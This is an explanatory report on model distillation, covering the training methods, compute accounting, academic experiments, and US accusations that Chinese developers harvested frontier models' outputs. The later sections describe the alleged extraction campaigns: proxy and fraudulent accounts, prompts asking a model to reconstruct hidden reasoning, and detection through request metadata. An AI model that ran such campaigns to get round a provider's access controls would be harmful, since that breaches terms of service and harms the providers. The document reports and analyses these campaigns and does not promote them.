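# Training on Leading Models' Outputs as a Substitute for Compute

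## What is distillation, and what compute could it replace?

Distillation is the training of one artificial intelligence model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. For example, if a start-up puts ten thousand questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 and trains its own small model on the answers, GPT-4 is the teacher and the small model is the student. For most of the technique's history, developers used it to make cheaper, faster versions of large models. It now also comes up in debates about competition between the United States and China, because it may let a developer with few chips benefit from computation that somebody else paid for.

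People in the field call that calculation compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, or in the chips that perform them. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

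The round number is based on rough figures. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute for the year, with $4.1 billion going to research and development and the rest to serving customers. MiniMax spent about $180 million in nine months and Z.ai about $192 million in six. At those rates, the two Chinese companies together would spend about $620 million in a full year, making the ratio eleven to one. For research and development alone, it is about seven to one. But MiniMax and Z.ai do not share their chips, and compared with each company separately, Anthropic's research compute cost 11 times as much as Z.ai's and 22 times as much as MiniMax's. The Chinese companies' figures come from stock-market filings, and Anthropic's come from press reports. Anthropic's spending has since grown to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

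Despite that gap, Chinese models trail American ones by months rather than years. The frontier is the capability level of the best models at a given date (the public frontier, if unreleased models are excluded), and the lag is the time between the frontier reaching some level and a trailing developer reaching it. Using an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. More recently, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, matched the public frontier of 93 days earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

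Epoch AI considers three ways a developer could stay that close on a tenth of the money: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and using the leaders' models. Leaders can copy methods too, so one with ten times the compute can adopt a follower's invention and keep its tenfold advantage. A leader has much less to gain from a weaker model's answers, which makes distillation the most promising of the three explanations. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, but calls this guess weak.

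### How a model is trained, and where a teacher comes in

Training has two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Given "the cat sat on the", for example, it learns to assign "mat" a high probability. Post-training then refines the model for tasks, reasoning and tool use. One post-training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, such as fifty thousand worked solutions to algebra problems. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem many times without example solutions to imitate. It is rewarded whenever an attempt passes a check, such as when code it wrote passes its tests.

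Models trained this way tend to work through a problem in writing before they answer. This writing is called the reasoning trace. A model asked for 17 × 24, for example, might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before answering 408. Providers often hide the trace or show only a summary. Outside developers reach the leading models mainly through an API, a paid interface that lets software send requests to a model and receive text back. An insurer's software might send in each claim letter and get back a two-line summary, and the insurer would pay by the token.

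Most distillation of the kind discussed here happens in supervised fine-tuning. The teacher writes the example answers that people or the developer's own models would otherwise have to produce.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

Distillation originally meant something narrower. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) started from the observation that a trained classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer, and that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information. A classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. A student model that learns to match all these probabilities learns which things resemble which, and it couldn't get that information from the label "BMW" alone.

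In practice the small probabilities are so small that they barely affect training, so the method flattens them first. If the network gives answer *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%, and the student sees hardly more than a label. At *T* = 5 they become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%, and the ordering of the wrong answers is plain. Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also had to match the large one's softened probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one bias term, the student still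 recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, a digit it had met only as a probability attached to other digits.

Distillation is now used more loosely to mean any training on text that another model generated. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes this practice as a form of synthetic data and points out that the original method does not work through an API, because providers do not expose the information it needs. The student gets only the token the teacher generated, not the probabilities of the alternatives. It therefore learns less from each token, though a long reasoning trace partly compensates by showing the intermediate steps. From here on, distillation has the looser meaning unless otherwise stated.

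When counting compute, it also matters who owns the teacher. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Google, which distils its larger Gemini models into Gemini Flash models to offer customers something faster and cheaper. Nobody objects to that, and academics routinely distil commercial models. Training a competing product on a rival's outputs, however, breaches the leading American companies' terms of service. These companies accuse several Chinese developers of doing so on a large scale, while Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. Google had to pay to train the large Gemini models before it could distil them, whereas a developer that distils a rival's model benefits from the rival's training run while paying only the API bill for it.

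### Two rules for counting FLOP

Two rules of thumb turn the size of a model into an amount of calculation. Both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A model consists of *N* parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which gives 2*N* FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again, so the total is 6*N* per token. For *D* tokens:

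- training ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*
- generating ≈ 2 × *N* × *D*

Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those *N* means the active parameters.

The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating the examples took about 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The total is about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four thousand times as much.

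The student was already a capable model before DeepSeek trained it on R1's examples. Pretraining a model of its size on, say, ten trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and R1's examples did not replace any of that compute, so distillation does not save a factor of four thousand.

The rules leave out the compute needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text and so matters most for long reasoning traces. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this extra compute equals 2*N* once the text's length in tokens reaches 12 times the width of the model's internal vectors. For a width of 5,000, that is 60,000 tokens, so the omission is minor for most examples of R1's length. FLOP also don't translate directly into chip-hours, because chips spend more of their time idle or waiting for memory when they generate text than when they train on it. Generating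 a token therefore takes more chip time, relative to training on one, than the ratio of 2 to 6 implies.

### The compute that a teacher might save

Distillation could most obviously replace compute in the final training run, the one that produces the released model. If a teacher's outputs are better training material than ordinary text, a student may reach a given score with fewer tokens or parameters. But final runs are a small part of research and development compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's over a slightly later period, and 22.6% of MiniMax's.

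Much of the remainder goes on exploration: trial runs at various scales, failed ideas and models that are never released. A follower can skip some of this, since the leader's product already shows what is achievable and its outputs show what good behaviour looks like. It is hard to say how much of this to credit to distillation, because followers also learn from publications, rumours and staff who move between companies. It is also unclear whether followers skip a great deal. If they did, their final runs should take a larger share of the budget than OpenAI's. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, though it falls to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai's barely fits. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

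Distillation replaces compute most directly in the generation and checking of training data. Lambert reports in Interconnects that the team behind Olmo 3, an openly documented American model, used millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits for synthetic data alone. A developer that buys the text through an API moves this work onto the provider's chips, and it can move the checking too by having the teacher grade the student's answers. A former Alibaba engineer, quoted in the Reuters investigation that ran as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), saw the attraction in reusing the result of one expensive query repeatedly. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper model translate them, and produced 10,750 training examples in two languages.

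Distillation cannot easily replace the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those takes most of the compute. Lambert argues that another model's attempts don't work as a substitute. A teacher can, however, give the student a better starting point. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred tries, so it needs about a hundred attempts for each success it can learn from. If fine-tuning on a teacher's traces first raises the rate to one in five, it needs about five. The developer still has to run the reinforcement learning, but wastes less compute on failed attempts.

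### The compute saving factor

The compute saving factor is the compute needed to reach a given score without distillation, divided by the compute the student uses to reach it with distillation. A factor of 3 means that the student used a third of the compute. The factor depends on the score one picks and even more on which compute one counts.

Suppose a developer divides its compute budget as OpenAI did in 2024, with a tenth for final training runs and nine tenths for everything else. If distillation only cut the compute for final runs by a factor of ten, total compute would fall from 100 units to 91, an overall factor of 1.1. If it only halved the rest, the total would fall to 55, a factor of 1.8. A controlled experiment on one training run can therefore show a large saving that has little effect on a company's total compute, and it would not detect savings elsewhere in the budget, which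 can be substantial.

Governments care about the size of this factor because of American export controls, which restrict China's supply of advanced chips. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a further rule has required licences since November 19, 2026, to limit Chinese companies' use of such chips in overseas data centres. But capability depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency with which a developer turns it into capability. A developer with a tenth of a rival's chips and an overall saving factor of 3 can do what would otherwise take three tenths of the rival's chips. One US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called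 it one reason among several, and Toner also thinks it is unlikely to be the main one.

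## How do a leading model's outputs become training data?

Companies rarely publish how they turn a teacher's outputs into training data, so the clearest accounts come from academics. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best method. They produced 1.2 million worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and science. Their teacher was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and their student was Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

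### From a list of questions to a trained student

The first step is to choose questions for the leading model to answer. Guha and colleagues compared 62 sources, including internet forums, programming contests, textbooks and questions that other models had made up. Using the one or two best sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen. It also helped to keep the harder questions, which they identified by having a model rate them or by measuring how much a model wrote in reply. They removed duplicates and any questions that closely resembled the tests they planned to use later.

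The teacher then answers each question several times. It draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so asking the same question 16 times gives 16 different solutions, and 75,000 questions give 1.2 million examples.

Some of the solutions will be wrong. A program can catch many of these by comparing the final answer with the known one, or by running code against tests. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, follow the usual procedure of discarding every solution whose final answer is wrong. But filtering may matter less than one would expect, since Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering answers and none significantly improved the student model.

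Even wrong solutions can be useful. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation*, Padarha (2025) sampled eight solutions to each of 7,279 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Padarha kept both good and bad solutions, gave better ones more weight, and penalised the student for assigning high probability to wrong ones. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 91.5% on GSM8K with this method, against 72.9% when it trained only on the best solutions. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, the method did worse, scoring 23.6% against 30.1% for training only on the best solutions.

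The student then trains on what is left. In the OpenThoughts project, this training raised the student's average score over 12 tests from 24% to 55%, and its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 8% to 53%.

For agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, each training example is a record of a whole session, with the teacher model's commands and the computer's responses. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 100,000 such sessions, and its average score on seven tests rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. The choice of tasks mattered more than any other step. Among 95 sources of tasks, the student model trained on the best source fixed 32% of the software bugs in a sample from the SWE-Bench test, while the one trained on the worst fixed none.

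After fine-tuning, a developer can continue with reinforcement learning. In a common version, group relative policy optimization, the student attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If two out of eight attempts pass, the student learns from those two, but if all eight fail, none scores above the average and the student learns nothing.

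This is why fine-tuning usually comes first. In the earlier example, a teacher's traces raised the student's success rate from one in a hundred to one in five, which would raise the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success from 8% to 83%. Raoof and colleagues found that an eight-billion-parameter student trained with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning did better than their best student trained in a single stage.

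### Matching a distribution and imitating a sample

Fine-tuning needs a measure of how far the student is from the teacher. A developer with full access to the teacher can compare their probabilities directly, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σᵥ *P*(*v*) log [*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)]

Here *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary, *P*(*v*) is the teacher's probability that *v* is the next token, and *Q*(*v*) is the student's. The divergence is zero if the two probabilities match for every token, and it grows when the student gives too little probability to tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. Training adjusts the student to reduce the divergence at every position in the text.

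A developer that has only the teacher's text uses the ordinary next-token loss:

*L* = −Σₜ log *Q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

The prompt is *x*, the teacher's token at position *t* is *y*ₜ, and the teacher's earlier tokens are *y*₍<ₜ₎. The loss is small if the student would probably have written the same text.

To see what the next-token loss leaves out, suppose the text so far is "The soup is" and the whole vocabulary consists of "hot", "warm" and "purple". The teacher happens to write "hot". Two students might compare with it like this, using natural logarithms:

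| | hot | warm | purple | KL divergence | Next-token loss on "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 35% | 5% | | |
| Student A | 40% | 55% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Student B | 40% | 5% | 55% | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Student A's probabilities for the next word in a description of soup are close to the teacher's, while student B puts most of its probability on "purple". The KL divergence from the teacher is nine times as large for B, but both students have the same next-token loss, because that loss depends only on the probability each gives to the word the teacher wrote.

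In principle, the missing information can be recovered from enough samples. *On-Policy Distillation*, an explainer by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher completed the sentence a hundred times, it would write "warm" about 35 times and "purple" about five, and student B would do much worse than A. But two long solutions soon diverge, so the student sees only one sample at most positions.

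API customers normally don't see the teacher's probabilities, so they have to use the next-token loss. Seeing the probabilities might not help much, because different families of models divide text into different tokens, as Kajitsuka and colleagues point out. If one model treats "unhappiness" as a single token while another splits it into "un", "happi" and "ness", they have no common list of tokens over which to compare probabilities. Training on the teacher's text avoids this problem because the student can split the text into its own tokens.

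### Four uses of a teacher

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes four uses of a leading model: writing examples, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning data and grading. The paper urges the US government to act against Chinese developers that distil American models.

When a teacher model generates training examples, the student's developer doesn't have to pay human experts to write them or use chip time to generate them with its own models. CNAS observes that China's industry for expert-written data is relatively underdeveloped and suggests that Chinese developers may rely on distillation instead. The student's developer may also get some of the teacher's original training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that openly available models often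 reproduce the meaning and structure of examples from their own post-training, though seldom the exact wording.

Training on a teacher's reasoning traces replaces the early part of the student's reinforcement learning. The teacher's developer may have used a lot of compute before its model learned to check its work or abandon a dead end, and a student can learn these habits by imitating the traces.

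To clean data, the teacher reads through a large collection and removes errors, duplicates and poor examples. This replaces human reviewers or, more often, chip time. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, reading 100 billion tokens takes about 2 × 50 billion × 100 billion = 10²² FLOP, about twelve times the compute used to train the 32-billion-parameter student in the earlier R1 example. Lambert writes in Interconnects that most distillation is of this rather benign kind, where a developer uses many tokens to get a few good ones. Raoof and colleagues, for example, had OpenAI's GPT-5 attempt their candidate tasks and kept the ones on which it wrote the most. Their student averaged 17.4% over three tests, compared with 14.1% when the tasks were chosen at random.

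Having a leading model grade the student's attempts saves the cost of human raters or a separate grading model. CNAS notes that any model can verify that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether a student's translation of an entire program into another programming language still works. DeepSeek did the grading itself for its V4 models. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model in training also graded attempts at tasks without a simple check, using written criteria, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve its grading too. A developer that sends attempts to a rival's model can skip that training and run the grading on somebody else's chips.

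### A teacher that scores the student's own text

A single grade for a whole attempt contains little information. If a student model writes three pages and gets the answer wrong, the grade doesn't show where the mistake was. Imitating the teacher's solutions gives the student feedback on every token, but only in situations that the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has seen no examples of how to recover, and its errors can compound.

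Thinking Machines Lab compares these methods to learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice ends up in. On-policy distillation is like having a coach rate every move the novice makes. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), by Agarwal and colleagues, introduced this method.

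The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token, given the text before it. The penalty for each token is log *Q* − log *P*, the student's log-probability minus the teacher's. If student B writes "The soup is purple", the penalty for "purple" is log 0.55 − log 0.05, or about 2.4, and training makes the word less likely. If B writes "warm" instead, the penalty is about −1.9, which is a reward. The average penalty over everything the student might write is the KL divergence with the two models swapped, KL(*Q* ‖ *P*).

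On-policy distillation takes relatively little compute because the small student generates the text and the large teacher processes it in a single pass. But it requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, and an ordinary API call returns only text that the teacher generates. A customer can ask the teacher to comment on a student's answer or score it out of ten, but such grading is much coarser than the probabilities. The method is therefore practical mainly for developers that own the teacher or can download it.

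DeepSeek's V4 models show what this looks like on a large scale. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, each with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It then combined their abilities in a single student by minimising

*L* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ KL(*Q* ‖ *P*ᵢ)

where *Q* is the student, *P*ᵢ is specialist number *i*, and the weight *w*ᵢ reflects how important that specialist is. On a mathematics problem, the student learns from the mathematics specialist.

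Many developers score only the token that the student wrote, as in the soup example. *DeepSeek-V4* describes this shortcut as noisy and often unstable, so DeepSeek compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary at every position. Storing that many numbers for every token of text would be impractical. DeepSeek instead saved the teacher's last internal vector at each position and recalculated the probabilities from it when needed. For a model of V4-Pro's dimensions, the vector has 7,168 entries, about one-eighteenth the number of probabilities. This method requires the teacher's weights, the parameter values that make up the model.

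All the teachers in this step were DeepSeek's own models, so V4's reliance on distillation isn't evidence that DeepSeek copied an American model. It doesn't rule out copying either, because DeepSeek first fine-tuned each specialist on example answers, which could have come from anywhere. Raoof and colleagues note that the technical report is more than 50 pages long but describes the training data in only two paragraphs.

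*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as other models trained with this method to learn from several specialists.

### Traces, summaries and bare answers

Outsiders are left with text, and how much they can learn from it depends on how much the provider shows. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested this with three commercial teachers and Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and on MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, and averaged the results over three runs:

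| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On GSM8K, nearly all of the improvement came from the traces, probably because these problems take several steps of arithmetic and a student trained only on final answers has to produce the number without working through them. On MATH, traces added only one to five points over training on questions and answers alone.

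Allouah and colleagues also trained students on summaries of the commercial models' reasoning. The students learned less from summaries than from full traces but still improved noticeably, and bare answers were generally the least useful. Replacing the full trace with a summary therefore weakens distillation but doesn't prevent it.

These gains look more dramatic than they are because the student initially solved fewer than one in a hundred grade-school problems. It probably hadn't learned to answer questions in the expected form, and part of the improvement must come from learning that. Meta also offers a post-trained version of the same model. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025), students made from that version scored 71% to 79% on GSM8K and 47% to 53% on MATH. The test conditions differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large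 gap.

The student didn't need a leading model to improve this much, either. In their main experiments, Allouah and colleagues used a free seven-billion-parameter teacher that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The same student reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, as well as it did with the commercial teachers. The experiment is good evidence that training on traces improves a student more than training on answers, but it shows little about what a strong student could gain from a frontier model.

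### When a stronger teacher makes a student worse

The model with the highest scores is not always the best source of training data. Guha and colleagues found that models trained on QwQ-32B's outputs did better than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, even though DeepSeek-R1 itself scored higher on the tests they cared about. Raoof and colleagues found the same pattern with agents.

One explanation is that the student is too small to follow the teacher's reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues trained students of different sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems, using either long, reflective traces or short, direct ones. A student with half a billion parameters averaged 14.8% after training on long traces and 19.5% after short ones. A student with 32 billion averaged 73.0% after long traces and 59.3% after short ones. In the Qwen family, long traces began to work better somewhere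 between three and seven billion parameters. The smallest students also learned more from a three-billion-parameter teacher than from one with 72 billion. For a three-billion-parameter student, a mixture of one long trace to four short ones worked better than either kind alone.

Kajitsuka and colleagues noticed that this comparison lacked a baseline. They measured the students before distillation as well and found that most had got worse after it, whichever teacher they had. These students had already had extensive post-training in mathematics, and imitating a teacher's solutions may have damaged their existing skills. Kajitsuka and colleagues then compared larger and smaller teachers on 15 reasoning tasks where the teachers were far ahead of the students. Distillation helped consistently on 11 of them, and when one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well.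 The advantage came mostly from the number of examples, since a better teacher solves more problems correctly and so supplies more usable solutions. The count of 11 is approximate because each task had a small test set and most results came from a single run.

A Chinese developer's main model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more, so it is probably large enough to learn from long traces. The risk of overwriting existing skills matters more. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had improved through reinforcement learning. When trained with a seven-billion-parameter teacher from the same family that had slightly higher scores, the student lost almost all of those gains, just as it did when its teacher was its own earlier version. The larger teacher had been trained in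 much the same way as that earlier version, and learning from it returned the student to the same way of reasoning.

In other experiments by the same team, a teacher that had learned something new through reinforcement learning helped the student much more than one that was merely larger. Training also worked better when the teacher and student already reasoned in similar ways. When they didn't, first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text could rescue a run that otherwise failed.

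A developer can't tell from a teacher's scores which of these outcomes to expect, so it has to experiment. Raoof and colleagues needed 160 chip-hours to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter student on just 10,000 examples, and they ran more than 100 experiments, for a total of at least 16,000 chip-hours. A developer that buys a rival's outputs still needs compute for these experiments, and each one takes more with a larger student.

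## Who is said to train on frontier outputs, and what do they reply?

Most of what outsiders know about which developers distil other companies' models comes from the US government and from American companies, which can see who sends requests to their models. Nearly all the developers they accuse are Chinese, and most of the replies have come from Chinese officials.

The accusations often merge three claims. In the case of OpenAI and DeepSeek, for example, the claims are that DeepSeek collected answers from OpenAI's models, that it trained its reasoning model R1 on those answers, and that R1 reasons as well as it does because of that training. OpenAI is in a good position to know whether somebody collected answers, because it can see the requests that reach its servers. But it can't see whether the answers were then used to train R1, to test it, to train some other model, or not at all. Measuring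 how much the answers improved R1 would require training a second R1 without them, which only DeepSeek could do.

### The accusations in order

Within days of DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it also began raising the matter privately, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). More accusations followed in early 2026. OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China, Google reported a campaign of 100,000 prompts (a figure Lawfare cites), and Anthropic gave counts for three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

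The White House also made the accusation in an April memorandum, which Axios summarised in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators, which Euronext reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published the longest list of accused companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

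| Date | Accuser | Accused | Accusation | Published in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Distilled OpenAI's models | No data |
| Early 2026 | Google | No named company | 100,000 prompts to Gemini | A short description |
| February 12, 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Was still trying to distil American models, by disguised methods | A general description |
| February 23, 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million exchanges with Claude, respectively | How Anthropic identified each company, and one sample prompt |
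| April 23, 2026 | White House | Foreign entities, mainly in China | "Industrial-scale" campaigns | No data |
| June 10, 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude | Dates and the number of accounts |
| September 8, 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Made distillation the core of their development | Lists of the teachers each company used |

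### What the American companies could see

Anthropic's three counts from February add up to about 16.5 million exchanges, each consisting of one request and the model's reply. MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. The Alibaba campaign was larger than those three combined and took 45 days.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers and fraudulent accounts. To identify them, Anthropic examined IP addresses and request metadata. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted that company's public product plans. In some cases, other American companies had seen the same behavior from the same customers. Anthropic says it is highly confident in all three identifications, but outsiders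 cannot check them because it has not published its logs.

The evidence is hard to publish in a convincing form because individual prompts and accounts can look innocuous. The sample prompt is an ordinary request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning. Anthropic says it detected the campaign because variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In the Alibaba figures, 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days come to 640,000 a day. But they were spread over almost 25,000 accounts, so each account averaged only about 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily send.

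Some of the requests look much more like attempts to produce training data than like ordinary use. Some DeepSeek prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write it out step by step, which is a way to get reasoning traces from a provider that doesn't show them. Others had Claude grade answers against written criteria, as developers do during reinforcement learning, or rewrite politically sensitive questions to pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot's requests focused on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces as well.

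MiniMax's requests were mostly about coding and tool use. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic takes this as a sign of a developer eager to capture the newest capabilities, but programmers who used Claude for their own work might also switch on the first day. MiniMax apparently had such programmers, since NSA, CISA and FBI write that it used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for internal software development. An agent can make dozens of requests during one task, so some of the 13 million exchanges may have been ordinary work. Anthropic maintains that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal usage, but it doesn't give a breakdown.

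Anthropic's post is therefore fairly strong evidence that the three developers collected Claude's outputs, and weaker evidence that they trained particular models on them. Anthropic also writes that these developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but it offers no measurements to support this. It has a stake in the claim as a competitor and as a longstanding supporter of export controls on chips. In the same post, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for those controls, because collecting and using outputs at scale also requires advanced chips.

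OpenAI has published less. In its February memo, quoted by Defense One (2026), it described evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models". This claim is about attempts and mostly concerns DeepSeek's next model, since R1 was already a year old. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' capabilities (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026, for Reuters). Free-riding implies that DeepSeek benefited, but the memo's description of evasive methods doesn't show by how much.

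The American companies' accusations are at least consistent with one another. In written testimony to the House select committee in April 2026, Mahmood counted Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that had accused Chinese developers. But the accusations are not fully independent, because the companies share information about suspected distillers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began doing so through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to a Bloomberg report that Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites.

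### What the US government added

In the White House memorandum, NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that foreign entities were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. He announced that the government would share intelligence about this with the companies. The memorandum names no company. According to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*, a State Department cable soon afterwards named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and asked American diplomats to raise the subject with foreign governments.

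In a passage quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios wrote that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but that they let foreign developers release products that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Five months later, the three security agencies made a stronger claim, calling distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development.

The agencies' advisory is much more specific than the memorandum. It gives a period and a list of teachers for each company, and usually a student:

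| Developer | Period | Teachers, according to the agencies | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | 18 entries from the same four families | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
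| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude 4.1 and 4.5 models, several GPT-5 versions | Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Not specified |

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the data to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning.

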